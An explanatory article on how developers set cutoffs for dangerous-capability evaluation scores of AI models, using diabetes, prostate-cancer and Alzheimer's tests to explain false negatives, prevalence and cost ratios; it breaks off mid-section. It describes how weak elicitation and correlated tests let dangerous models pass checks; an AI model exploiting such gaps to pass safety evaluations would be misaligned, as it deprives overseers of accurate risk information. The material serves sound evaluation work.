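# Cutoffs for dangerous-capability scores: turning test results into AI release decisions

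## From a score to a yes-or-no decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how far an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone cause serious harm, or cause it on its own. The companies that build the most advanced models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Amazon, run these tests before release and often during training. Most of the tests concern cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Alignment tests, by contrast, check whether a model behaves as its developers intended. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, gives the example of a model that is dangerous but not misaligned because it obediently helps a malicious user. A skill, however impressive, is dangerous only when it brings a particular person closer to a particular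 harm than the tools that person already has.

The tests produce scores on a roughly continuous scale, such as the percentage of virology questions a model answers correctly or the share of simulated break-ins it completes. The decisions that depend on these scores have few options. A company releases the model or holds it back, and applies its ordinary safeguards or stronger ones. Many developers have published safety frameworks that commit them to certain measures if a model turns out to have certain abilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show it had crossed a threshold.

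Doctors have been turning numbers into yes-or-no decisions for much longer. A laboratory reports a blood value, and the doctor decides whether to treat the patient. The medical terms for errors in these decisions apply to AI almost unchanged, although some of the quantities involved are much harder to measure for a model than for a disease.

### Threshold, test and cutoff

A *capability threshold* is the level of real-world dangerous ability, stated in words, at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards or must halt. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI then requires robust safeguards before release. At the "Critical" threshold, which includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat,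 OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This wording dates from April 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the document.

Capability thresholds are easy to confuse with two other kinds. A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model; the European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm directly; American aviation rules, for example, limit catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight-hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes risk thresholds as more principled but recommends that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because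 estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. Capabilities are easier to measure, but they are an imperfect proxy for risk, since the harm also depends on how many people want to cause it and how well society has prepared.

A developer can rarely test a worded threshold directly. To learn whether a novice could build a weapon with a model's help, someone would have to let novices try. Developers instead use a test that stands in for the threshold: exam questions, a mock computer network to break into, or an *uplift trial*, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without the model. The choice of stand-in can greatly affect the conclusion. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153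 participants and models from mid-2025 found no significant effect on completing the multistage work itself. A worded threshold about "creating" a threat is closer to completing that work than to writing a protocol.

The *cutoff* is the score at which a test result starts to count as positive. In a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI calls cutoffs "indicative thresholds", which are performance levels fixed in advance that indicate a model may have reached a capability threshold. The "may" is there because the score is only evidence about whether the model has reached it. Setting the cutoff is one of the hardest parts of an assessment, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, because somebody has to judge what score means that a model really lowers the barriers to harm. Some developers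 set the cutoff at the performance of human experts, while others ask specialists for a judgement and add a margin for uncertainty.

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, work through an imaginary case about employees who might use a model to attack the infrastructure they work on. They start from the decision whether to allow deployment, narrow the threat to insiders, and identify the ability that matters most, which is spreading through a network from inside. They then set the threshold at the model writing code that does this and causes damage in 10% of attempts. The steps before the threshold follow fairly naturally from one another, but nothing in the threat itself makes 10% a better choice than 5% or 20%. That is a good reason for their advice that experts settle the figure while they design the test, because it is much harder to agree on a threshold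 once everyone can see which side of it the model is on.

A study of an unreleased Amazon model shows how much work it can take to turn a threshold's wording into a number. Amazon sets its CBRN threshold at a model whose expert-level instruction would enable a non-specialist to "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon", beyond what public tools allow. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) collected written attack plans from 527 participants, most of whom had a little scientific training. Some used the model and others used an ordinary search engine. Experts who did not know which tool had been used for each plan then estimated, among other things, the chance that it would end in the delivery of a weapon, which served as the measure of "reliably".

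The researchers based the cutoffs on historical cases. Of 387 chemical plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent, 214, or about 55%, got as far as using one. An average estimate of 55% or more would therefore be a positive result for chemical weapons. The researchers used the same reasoning for biological and radiological plots. For nuclear weapons, they used the share of known thefts of material in which the authorities never recovered what was stolen.

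| Domain | Cutoff, from past cases | Average for model-assisted plans | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 55% | 11% | Negative |
| Biological | 26% | 7% | Negative |
| Radiological | 7% | 23% | Positive |
| Nuclear | 17% | 8% | Negative |

One word thus led to four cutoffs, and the 23% that was positive for radiological weapons would have been negative for chemical or biological ones. The radiological cutoff is only about 7% because just 3 of 42 past plots succeeded, and one more success would have raised it to almost 10%. Few people would call a plan with a 7% chance of working reliable. The cutoff marks the point at which the plans look as promising as those of past plotters, which is worth worrying about but doesn't match the wording of the threshold.

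The results also depended on how the experts' estimates were combined. Gupta and colleagues took the lower of two averages, one from technical experts and one from specialists in terrorist operations. This choice made no difference to the results for delivery, but it did affect those for the chance of mass casualties. The technical experts put that chance at 2.6% for the biological plans, and the operational specialists put it at 19.6%. The cutoff was 4%, so using the lower figure changed the result from positive to negative. Chemical plans were positive on this measure either way. Only the radiological plans exceeded both cutoffs and showed a material improvement over the plans that people wrote without the model. The developers trained the model further to address the radiological problem and updated its content filters, and in a retest the model no longer exceeded the cutoffs.

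### False negatives and false positives

A *positive result* is a score on the dangerous side of the cutoff, and a *negative result* is a score on the other side. Similarly, a positive medical test indicates disease. A *false negative* is a negative result for a model that has the dangerous capability, or for a patient who has the disease. A *false positive* is a positive result for a model that lacks the capability, or for a patient who doesn't have the disease.

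A false negative means that a company releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. The damage could be very large, and if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot take them back. A false positive delays a harmless model or leads to needless restrictions on it, such as filters that block biologists' legitimate questions. Gekker and colleagues add that people who see needless restrictions may, over time, stop trusting the test and then ignore it when the danger is real.

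Most people in the field consider a false negative worse than a false positive. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may prefer to send too many models for closer examination, since missing a harmful capability is worse than doing some extra testing. That is persuasive when a positive result leads to another test, but less obviously right when it leads to months of delay. The tests themselves tend to err towards false negatives, since most AI risk evaluations lean towards underestimating the worst case, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). One reason is that a score depends on *elicitation*, the prompting, tools, training and computing time that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. Testers may fail to find the best methods before release, and users may find them months later.

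Four proportions describe how often a test is right. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, defines them by sorting everyone who takes a medical test into true and false positives and true and false negatives. For AI models they read:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of truly dangerous models that test positive: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives).
- *Specificity* is the share of harmless models that test negative: true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives).
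- *Positive predictive value* is the probability that a positive result is correct: true positives ÷ all positives.
- *Negative predictive value* is the probability that a negative result is correct: true negatives ÷ all negatives.

People often mistake sensitivity for positive predictive value. Trevethan compares this to reasoning that because dogs have four legs, an animal with four legs is likely to be a dog. One shoulder test in his article has a sensitivity of 96% but a specificity of only 7%. Nearly everybody tests positive, whether or not they have the condition, and a positive result is right only 15% of the time. Predictive values also depend on *prevalence*, the share of those tested who have the condition or the capability.

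Calculating any of this requires a *reference standard*, the best available way of finding the truth, to check the test against. Doctors used to call it the "gold standard", but the more modest term has spread because even the definitive tests have flaws. For a tumour, the reference standard might be a biopsy. Dangerous AI capabilities seldom have anything comparable. Gupta and colleagues could not let anyone carry out a plan, so they cannot count how many of their positives and negatives were correct. Developers therefore generally choose cutoffs without knowing the resulting sensitivity or specificity.

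### Moving the cutoff

Suppose that on a hypothetical test, harmless models score 40 on average and dangerous models score 60. Scores within each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of models score within 10 points of their group's average. The groups overlap, with some dangerous models scoring below 50 and some harmless ones above it.

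For a cutoff *c*, the sensitivity is Φ((60 − *c*)/10) and the specificity is Φ((*c* − 40)/10), where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a normal distribution below the point *z* standard deviations above the average. A cutoff of 50 is one standard deviation from each average, and Φ(1) is 0.84, so the test catches 84% of dangerous models and clears 84% of harmless ones. The table also gives the counts for 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous.

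| Cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Dangerous models missed (of 100) | Harmless models flagged (of 900) | Positive results that are right | Negative results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 98% | 50% | 2 | 450 | 18% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 84% | 84% | 16 | 143 | 37% | 98% |
| 60 | 50% | 98% | 50 | 20 | 71% | 95% |

Lowering the cutoff from 50 to 40 catches 14 more dangerous models but also flags 307 more harmless ones. Raising it from 50 to 60 flags 122 fewer harmless models but misses 34 more dangerous ones. Moving the cutoff can't reduce both errors at once, because the scores of dangerous and harmless models overlap. The best choice depends on how serious each error is. Some medical tests use two cutoffs and leave results between them undecided.

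Many people are surprised that only 37% of positive results are correct when the test is right about 84% of models in either group. The figure is low because there are far more harmless models than dangerous ones. The test catches 84 of the 100 dangerous models, but it also flags 143 of the 900 harmless ones. Negative results are correct 98% of the time, which is less impressive than it looks because 90% of the models were harmless to begin with. A negative result lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 2%.

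If prevalence changes, these figures change too, even with the same test and cutoff. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, only 5% of positive results at a cutoff of 50 are right. If half are dangerous, 84% of positive results are right, but 16% of negative results are wrong. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* reached the same conclusion about tuberculosis tests. Whatever a test's sensitivity and specificity, prevalence determines how many cases it misses and how many healthy people are treated needlessly. This is a problem for AI because nobody knows the prevalence of dangerous models, and it probably rises as models improve. A negative result may therefore be less reliable for the next generation of models than for the current one.

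Only a better test reduces both errors. If the invented test had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 10, the two groups would barely overlap. A cutoff of 50 would give a sensitivity and specificity of 98% each, and if one model in ten were dangerous, a positive result would be right 83% of the time.

Combining several tests can produce a better one. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, calculated how well this works when a model must pass a certain number of tests before release. In his main example, each test passes an unacceptable model 30% of the time and fails an acceptable one 5% of the time, and unacceptable models outnumber acceptable ones by a hundred to one. If the tests err independently and a model must pass at least 15 of 20, more than 99% of the models that meet this requirement are acceptable, and the rule rejects almost no acceptable models.

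The result is much worse if the tests err together, so that when one misses a flaw, the others tend to miss it too. With a correlation of 0.3 between the underlying scores, even a rule of 20 passes out of 20 leaves 14% of the cleared models unacceptable, and it rejects 44% of the acceptable ones. Reaching 99% by requiring a pass on every test would take 74 tests and would reject about 70% of the acceptable models. These figures are calculated from assumed error rates, not measured from any company's process. A dozen question sets on virology probably miss many of the same flaws, and a thirteenth would add little. Pollanen advises teams to measure how far their tests err together before choosing between a stricter rule, more tests and different tests.

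## Diabetes and prostate cancer: is there a natural place to cut?

Choosing a cutoff would be easy if harm began abruptly at some score. Nobody would need to argue over whether a model should count as dangerous when its attack code works in 5%, 10% or 20% of attempts. In 1997 a committee of diabetes experts thought it had found something close to such a score for blood glucose. Prostate cancer is harder because the risk rises gradually from the lowest test values, so doctors have to decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing one cancer.

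### Eye damage and the diabetes cutoffs

Diabetes is a group of diseases in which the blood carries too much glucose, which over the years damages the eyes, kidneys, nerves and heart. Doctors usually diagnose it with one of two blood tests. Fasting plasma glucose is the concentration of glucose after at least eight hours without food, and a result is positive at 126 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), or 7.0 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), and above. HbA1c, or glycated haemoglobin, reflects the average glucose level over the previous two to three months, and its cutoff is 6.5%. Unless the patient has clear symptoms, the doctor repeats the test before making a diagnosis.

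Both cutoffs come from studies of retinopathy, damage to the small blood vessels at the back of the eye that can lead to loss of sight. According to the American Diabetes Association's *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes Mellitus* (2010), the 1997 committee looked at three studies of glucose and retinopathy, in Pima Indians, Egyptians and participants in an American national health survey. In each population, retinopathy was rare up to a certain glucose level and steadily more common above it. That level was similar in all three, which helped the committee settle on 126 mg/dL. An international committee used similar evidence in 2009 to choose the HbA1c cutoff, which the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in *Use of Glycated Haemoglobin (HbA1c) in the Diagnosis of Diabetes Mellitus* (2011).

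An outcome-based cutoff like this ties the number to a harm that patients care about, but it depends on how well researchers have recorded that harm, which was a weakness of the early studies. Wong, Liew and colleagues (2008), in *Relation between fasting glucose and retinopathy for diagnosis of diabetes*, repeated the analysis with 11,423 people from two Australian studies and one American one, using several photographs of each eye. Retinopathy became more common as glucose rose, but they found no consistent glucose level at which the increase began.

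| Study | Retinopathy below 7.0 mmol/L | Retinopathy at 7.0 mmol/L or above | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Mountains (Australia) | 10.4% | 31.4% | 14.8% | 95.8% |
| AusDiab (Australia) | 7.4% | 17.8% | 39.1% | 80.8% |
| MESA (United States) | 13.4% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 91.4% |

Eye damage was at least twice as common above the cutoff in every study, so the cutoff separates people at higher risk from people at lower risk. But most people with eye damage were below it, because far more people have low glucose values than high ones. In the Blue Mountains study, 310 of the 364 people with retinopathy were below the cutoff.

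Liew and Wong, writing in Retina Today (2008), attributed the disagreement with the earlier work to how the three original studies examined the eye. In one study, doctors looked into the eye with a hand-held instrument, and the other two relied on a single photograph of the retina. Both methods cover only a small part of the retina and miss mild damage. The early studies therefore found retinopathy in only 2% to 4% of people with low glucose, when the true figure was probably 7% to 13%. The missed cases made the low range look almost free of disease and the rise above it look like a step. They also explain much of why the early studies reported sensitivities above 80%.

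This doesn't settle the matter, because mild retinopathy has other causes, including high blood pressure. In a Chinese study, *The Association of Retinopathy and Plasma Glucose and HbA1c*, 15% of the people with retinopathy had normal glucose, and they did not differ from other people with normal glucose in any measured risk factor. Many of the "misses" in the table may therefore be people who have damaged eyes but no diabetes. *Glycemic thresholds for diabetes-specific retinopathy* (Colagiuri et al., 2011) pooled nine studies with 44,623 participants and counted only moderate or worse damage, which is more specific to diabetes. Such damage was uncommon below a fasting glucose of about 6.0 mmol/L and became more common above that. According to WHO's tabulation of these data, a cutoff of 6.5 mmol/L had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 81%, much better than any result in the table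 above.

Even so, the relationship that Colagiuri and colleagues plotted was a curve that turned upwards below the official cutoff. Wong and colleagues had also looked at moderate retinopathy separately, and it rose continuously in two of their three populations. Most plausibly, the risk bends upwards somewhere in this range, and where it bends depends on how severe eye damage must be before researchers count it.

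Later work on HbA1c fits that reading. *Diagnosing type 2 diabetes using Hemoglobin A1c* (Butler, English and colleagues, 2020) combined studies of people without a known diagnosis and found retinopathy in 3.4% of those with HbA1c below 6.0%, 2.3% of those between 6.0% and 6.4%, and 7.8% of those at 6.5% or above. That supports a cutoff near 6.5%, but three wide bands are too few to show whether prevalence jumps or rises steeply. *Association of A1C and fasting plasma glucose levels with diabetic retinopathy prevalence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2009) looked directly for the HbA1c level at which the slope changes, using data from 1,066 Americans aged 40 or over, and placed it at 5.5%.

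In the studies that WHO reviewed, the best HbA1c cutoff for retinopathy ranged from 5.7% to 7.6%. Differences between populations explain some of that spread, but the method matters too. Three methods applied to the Pima data alone gave cutoffs of 5.7%, 6.1% and 7.0%. If the risk of retinopathy rose sharply at one HbA1c level, the results would have agreed more closely. The official cutoffs for HbA1c and fasting glucose don't identify all the same people as diabetic either, although both refer to the same kind of harm. If doctors screened everyone, the HbA1c cutoff would find a third fewer undiagnosed cases than the fasting glucose cutoff.

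Diabetes in pregnancy shows how a committee can set a cutoff when risk has no sudden jump. A study of about 25,000 pregnant women found that the risk of complications for mother and baby rose continuously with glucose, even within the range that doctors had considered normal. An international group therefore set the cutoffs at the glucose values where the odds of a bad outcome reached 1.75 times the odds for women with average glucose. The group could calculate the odds at each glucose value from the data, but it had to use its own judgment to choose 1.75 as the limit.

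Other cutoffs have less to do with outcomes. In 2003 an American expert committee lowered the bottom of the "prediabetes" range for fasting glucose from 110 to 100 mg/dL, partly so that two tests would identify similar numbers of people. WHO kept 110. The American Diabetes Association later called the lower limit for HbA1c "somewhat arbitrary" and recommended choosing it by weighing the consequences of missing future patients against those of treating people who would never have become ill. Weighing these errors is a better starting point than looking for a natural cutoff, but it requires accurate counts of both.

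### Cancers that nobody had looked for

Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is a protein made by the prostate, and a high level in the blood can be a sign of cancer. American doctors began using it widely for screening in the late 1980s. According to *Beyond PSA*, a review of prostate testing, the common cutoff of 4 nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL) came from a 1990s consensus that aimed to balance sensitivity and specificity.

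For years the test seemed to work well at that value. MDedge's *Screening for prostate cancer* cites a combined analysis of earlier studies in which a PSA above 4 had a sensitivity of 72.1% and a specificity of 93.2%. But the reference standard for prostate cancer is a biopsy, in which a doctor takes tissue samples with a needle, and men in these studies had one only if their PSA or physical examination was abnormal. A man with a low PSA and a tumour too small to feel had no biopsy, so his tumour wasn't counted as a missed cancer. This is called *verification bias*, in which researchers check positive results more thoroughly than negative ones and therefore undercount false negatives.

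A Finnish screening trial shows the effect on a large scale. *Sojourn-time-corrected receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC) for prostate specific antigen (PSA) test* covered 713 cancers found by screening or diagnosed before the next screening round. Only 40 were in the 17,890 men with a PSA below 3, and the sensitivity at a cutoff of 4 was 86.3%. Those 40 were diagnosed between rounds, so any cancers that stayed hidden for longer did not count against the test.

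The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial let researchers look for the missing cancers. It ran at 221 American centres from 1993 to 2003 and enrolled 18,882 healthy men aged 55 or over, all with a PSA of 3.0 or less and a normal physical examination at the start. The men had both tests every year for seven years. Doctors recommended a biopsy when a man's PSA exceeded 4.0 or his examination was abnormal. At the end, they recommended one to every man not yet diagnosed with cancer. *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen* (Thompson, Ankerst and colleagues, 2005) analysed the placebo group. Of 8,575 men with usable test results, 5,587 had at least one biopsy, and 1,225 of those (21.9%) had cancer.

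| PSA cutoff (ng/mL) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 83.4% | 38.9% |
| 2.1 | 52.6% | 72.5% |
| 3.1 | 32.2% | 86.7% |
| 4.1 | 20.5% | 93.8% |

At roughly the usual cutoff, the test found a fifth of the cancers in the trial, compared with nearly three-quarters in the earlier studies. Selective checking could produce such a gap. In the trial, 251 of the men with cancer had a PSA above 4.0 and 974 did not. Suppose doctors had biopsied all the men above 4.0 but only one in ten of the others. They would have found 251 cancers above the cutoff and about 97 below it, for an apparent sensitivity of 251 ÷ 348, or 72%. The one-in-ten figure is invented, so the close match with the earlier studies is partly luck, but the two calculations use the same test and differ only in which men had biopsies.

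AI developers could easily make the same mistake. If a company runs expensive uplift trials only on models that score high on a cheap set of questions, it will find few dangerous models among the low scorers, because it barely tested them.

The trial's figures are imperfect. About a third of the men never had a biopsy, and a reader responding to the BMJ's *Study highlights insensitivity of PSA screening* (2005) pointed out that those who did were more likely to have a PSA above 4.0 or an abnormal examination, so some verification bias probably remains. Biopsies also miss tumours. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* cites a study of cadavers in which a 12-sample biopsy found only 36% to 53% of all prostate cancers, although it found 80% of the clinically significant ones. The trial also excluded men who started with a PSA above 3.0, so its figures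 may not hold for men having their first test.

A more serious objection is about what should count as a miss. Another BMJ reader argued that at least half of prostate cancers in older men would never cause symptoms or threaten their lives, and that finding these only leads to anxiety and needless treatment. A Dutch study of 19,970 men gives this some support. MDedge's *Biopsy Is Discouraged in Men With PSA Less Than 3 ng/mL* reports that men who started with a PSA below 3 ng/mL had a twentyfold lower risk of dying of prostate cancer over 12 years than men who started higher. PSA is therefore better at warning of deadly cancers than at detecting cancer of any kind. As with eye damage, the test's sensitivity depends on which outcome researchers choose.

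### The ROC curve and Youden's index

A *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* plots one point for every possible cutoff of a test. The vertical axis is sensitivity, and the horizontal axis is 1 minus specificity, the share of healthy people who test positive. For PSA, a cutoff of 4.1 lies near the bottom left, with 20.5% of cancers found and 6.2% of healthy men flagged. Lowering the cutoff to 1.1 moves the point to the upper right, at 83.4% and 61.1%. A useless test produces a diagonal line because it flags ill and healthy people at the same rate, while a perfect test's curve reaches the top left corner.

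The area under the curve measures how well a test separates the two groups, and it doesn't depend on a cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ill person has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Thompson and colleagues measured 0.68 for PSA and any prostate cancer, and 0.83 for the most aggressive tumours. For fasting glucose and retinopathy, the area was only 0.56 to 0.61 in the three studies by Wong and colleagues. The invented model test in the previous section has an area of 0.92, which is better than most of the real tests here.

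Researchers often choose the cutoff with the highest *Youden's index*, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. The index is highest where the curve is furthest above the diagonal (Klotsche, Ferger and colleagues, 2009, *A novel nonparametric approach for estimating cut-offs in continuous risk indicators*). For the four PSA cutoffs, it is 0.22 at 1.1, 0.25 at 2.1, 0.19 at 3.1 and 0.14 at 4.1, so a researcher using it would choose 2.1.

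People like the index partly because they can use it without discussing the consequences of errors or the prevalence of disease. Reibnegger and Schrabmair (2014), in *Optimum binary cut-off threshold of a diagnostic test*, recommended it after simulating thousands of data sets, because the cutoff it produced hardly moved when they varied prevalence from 10% to 90%. That stability is useful for estimating where two groups of scores cross, but it is a drawback when deciding whom to treat, because a positive result is much more likely to be correct when 90% of people are ill than when 10% are.

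### Putting a price on each error

Whether to act on a given score depends on how likely the disease is at that score and how harmful each mistake would be. The harm of a mistake is how much worse the result is than if the person had been handled correctly. Acting is worthwhile when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. For example, if a false negative is ten times as harmful as a false positive, acting is worthwhile when the odds of disease are above one to ten.

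The odds come from two quantities. Before the test, they are prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence). The test result multiplies them by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more common that score is among ill people than among healthy ones. Rearranging gives the cost rule:

Acting is warranted when the score's likelihood ratio exceeds ((1 − prevalence) / prevalence) × (harm from a false positive / harm from a false negative).

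The likelihood ratio of a score is the slope of the ROC curve at that score. The rule therefore chooses the cutoff where the slope equals the right-hand side, as Smits (2010) notes in an appendix to *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*.

The table applies this to 1,000 men like those in the trial, of whom 220 (22%) have cancer and 780 do not. A false alarm counts as one unit. A missed cancer counts as one unit in the column for equal costs and as ten in the last column.

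| Rule | Cancers missed | False alarms | Total cost, equal costs | Total cost, a miss costs ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone | 0 | 780 | 780 | 780 |
| Cutoff 1.1 | 37 | 477 | 514 | 847 |
| Cutoff 2.1 | 104 | 215 | 319 | 1,255 |
| Cutoff 3.1 | 149 | 104 | 253 | 1,594 |
| Cutoff 4.1 | 175 | 48 | 223 | 1,798 |
| Flag no one | 220 | 0 | 220 | 2,200 |

Among the four cutoffs, 4.1 does the least harm if the two errors are equally bad, and 1.1 does the least if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. In both cases, though, ignoring the test does slightly better. If the errors are equally bad, a PSA result justifies calling a man positive only when its likelihood ratio exceeds 78/22, or about 3.5. A BMJ reader calculated the ratios from the trial's data, and the highest was 3.39, for PSA values between 4.1 and 6.0. If a miss is ten times as bad, the ratio has to exceed only 0.35,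 and even men with a PSA of 1.0 or less are above that, at about 0.43. A weak test is useful only when the harm of a miss, relative to a false alarm, falls in a middle range.

That range is fairly easy to work out from the table. Lowering the cutoff from 4.1 to 3.1 detects 26 more cancers and adds 56 false alarms, or about two for each extra cancer. Going from 2.1 to 1.1 adds about four false alarms per extra cancer, and going from 1.1 to flagging everyone adds about eight. A cutoff of 1.1 is therefore the best choice for anyone who thinks a missed cancer is between four and eight times as bad as a false alarm. *Prostate-specific antigen levels in the United States* (2005) reports that some people proposed lowering the cutoff to 2.5 after the trial. On these figures, that would make sense for someone who thinks a missed cancer is around two and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

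Smits points out that a decision-maker seldom needs an exact ratio, and that knowing which error is worse already helps. The PSA figures only partly support this, because knowing that a miss is worse than a false alarm more or less rules out flagging no one but leaves all four cutoffs possible. A rough range for the ratio, such as "between four and eight", would be enough to choose one.

### The cost ratio inside Youden's index

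These judgements are built into the index. It gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity, but those points usually represent different numbers of people. Among the 1,000 men above, one point of sensitivity is 2.2 men with cancer, and one point of specificity is 7.8 men without it. Trading the points one for one therefore means accepting about 3.5 false alarms to avoid each miss. Youden wrote that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives", but Smits showed that this is true only when half of the people tested are ill.

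Youden's index weights a miss (1 − prevalence) / prevalence times as heavily as a false alarm. With that ratio, the right-hand side of the cost rule is always 1, so prevalence doesn't affect the cutoff.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss implied by Youden's index, in false alarms |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 22% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 0.33 |

Smits doubts that anyone's values change in this way. An oncologist would hardly consider a missed lung cancer less serious in men than in women just because the disease is more common in men. He objects to using the index by default, but thinks it can suit a health system that screens for rare diseases. A positive result there may only mean a visit to the doctor, so it is reasonable to give misses a heavy weight.

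Zerenner, Manohar and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease*, repeat the misunderstanding that Youden's index gives equal weight to false positives and false negatives. In their own data, from 1,094 people with Parkinson's disease, the weights were far from equal. On a 30-point memory and thinking test, in which low scores are a bad sign, the index put the cutoff for dementia at 23 or below. Doctors had diagnosed dementia at only 2.3% of the visits, so using that cutoff amounts to treating one missed case as about 42 times as bad as a false alarm. The cutoff that would label about the right number of people as having dementia was lower, at 17. The researchers reasonably conclude that the best cutoff depends on what the test is for.

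### A cutoff for the invented models

The same rule gives a cutoff for the invented model test. With averages of 40 for harmless models and 60 for dangerous ones, and a standard deviation of 10, the likelihood ratio of a score *x* works out at e<sup>(*x* − 50)/5</sup>. A score of 50 is equally common among harmless and dangerous models, and each additional 5 points multiplies the ratio by about 2.7. Setting this equal to the right-hand side of the rule gives

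cutoff = 50 + 5 × ln[((1 − prevalence) / prevalence) × (cost of a false positive / cost of a false negative)],

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous and that releasing a dangerous model is 20 times as costly as holding back a harmless one. The expression in square brackets is then 9 × 1/20 = 0.45, its logarithm is about −0.8, and the cutoff falls from 50 to about 46. Among 1,000 models, the lower cutoff misses 8 dangerous ones instead of 16 and flags 247 harmless ones instead of 143.

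| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 61 |
| 10% | 20 | 46 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 26 |
| 1% | 20 | 58 |
| 50% | 20 | 35 |

Doubling the weight given to a miss lowers the cutoff by only about 3.5 points, so a developer can misjudge that weight by a factor of two without doing much damage, but an error of a factor of 50 matters a great deal. If a miss counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, the best cutoff is 26, which would flag more than 90% of the harmless models. In that case, the developer might as well put strong safeguards on every model until it has a better test, just as flagging every man was the best choice when a missed cancer counted as much as ten false alarms.

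To use the rule, a developer would have to state how likely it thought the model was to be dangerous before the test, and how many harmless models it would hold back to avoid releasing one dangerous one. It would also need to define "dangerous" precisely enough for someone to check, and estimate how often dangerous and harmless models get each score. Those estimates are the hardest to supply, because Thompson and colleagues had 1,225 men with cancer and 4,362 without it, while a developer may not have a single model that everyone agrees is dangerous. How many harmless models to hold back is a value judgement, and a company could publish a range for it now.

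A developer that chooses a cutoff without stating these numbers is still assuming values for them. Suppose it uses a cutoff of 50 and believes that one model in ten is dangerous. It is then treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. If it later believes that half of its new models are dangerous, keeping the same cutoff would mean treating the two errors as equally bad. To keep the ratio at nine to one, it would have to lower the cutoff to 39.

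## Alzheimer's blood tests: two cutoffs and a gray zone

With a single cutoff, a patient who scores just above it gets the same result as one who scores far above it, although the lower score is much weaker evidence of disease. Some tests therefore have two cutoffs. Doctors treat the condition as absent below the lower one, the *rule-out cutoff*, and as present above the higher one, the *rule-in cutoff*. If a score falls in the *gray zone* between them, the result is inconclusive and the doctor needs other evidence. The first blood test for Alzheimer's disease that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared has this design.

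### What the tests measure

In Alzheimer's disease, the protein amyloid forms plaques between nerve cells in the brain, and another protein, tau, forms tangles inside them. The abnormal tau carries extra phosphate groups, and a little of this phosphorylated tau, or p-tau, reaches the blood plasma, where a laboratory can measure it. The numbers in p-tau181 and p-tau217 give the position of the phosphate on the protein. *Cut‐points and gray zones* (Hazan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review for doctors new to these tests, reports that p-tau217 has consistently been the more accurate of the two.

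Researchers check the blood tests against two older ways of finding amyloid. A positron emission tomography (PET) scan shows plaques with a radioactive tracer, and a spinal fluid test uses cerebrospinal fluid that a doctor draws from the lower back with a needle. Both are imperfect reference standards. When companies compared their spinal fluid tests with scans to win approval, one test had 97% sensitivity and 84% specificity, while another had 88% sensitivity and 92% specificity. Scans also need a cutoff, and studies have put it anywhere from 13.5 to 24 on the standard amyloid scale, so a blood test can look better or worse depending on which scan cutoff the researchers chose.

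A person can have amyloid without having dementia. According to a figure Hazan and colleagues cite, 41% of cognitively normal people in their eighties have amyloid. Many of them will die before they develop dementia. As with PSA and prostate cancer, a test can detect the pathology accurately and still lead a doctor to misjudge what will harm the patient.

### Trouble near the line

Errors occur near a cutoff partly because the measurement varies. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for a p-tau181 test from the Swiss company Roche describes a check on this variation. The test has a single cutoff of 0.722 picograms per millilitre. A laboratory measured each blood sample 90 times, using three batches of chemicals. A sample that averaged 0.658 was negative 82 times and positive 8 times, while one that averaged 0.840 was positive every time.

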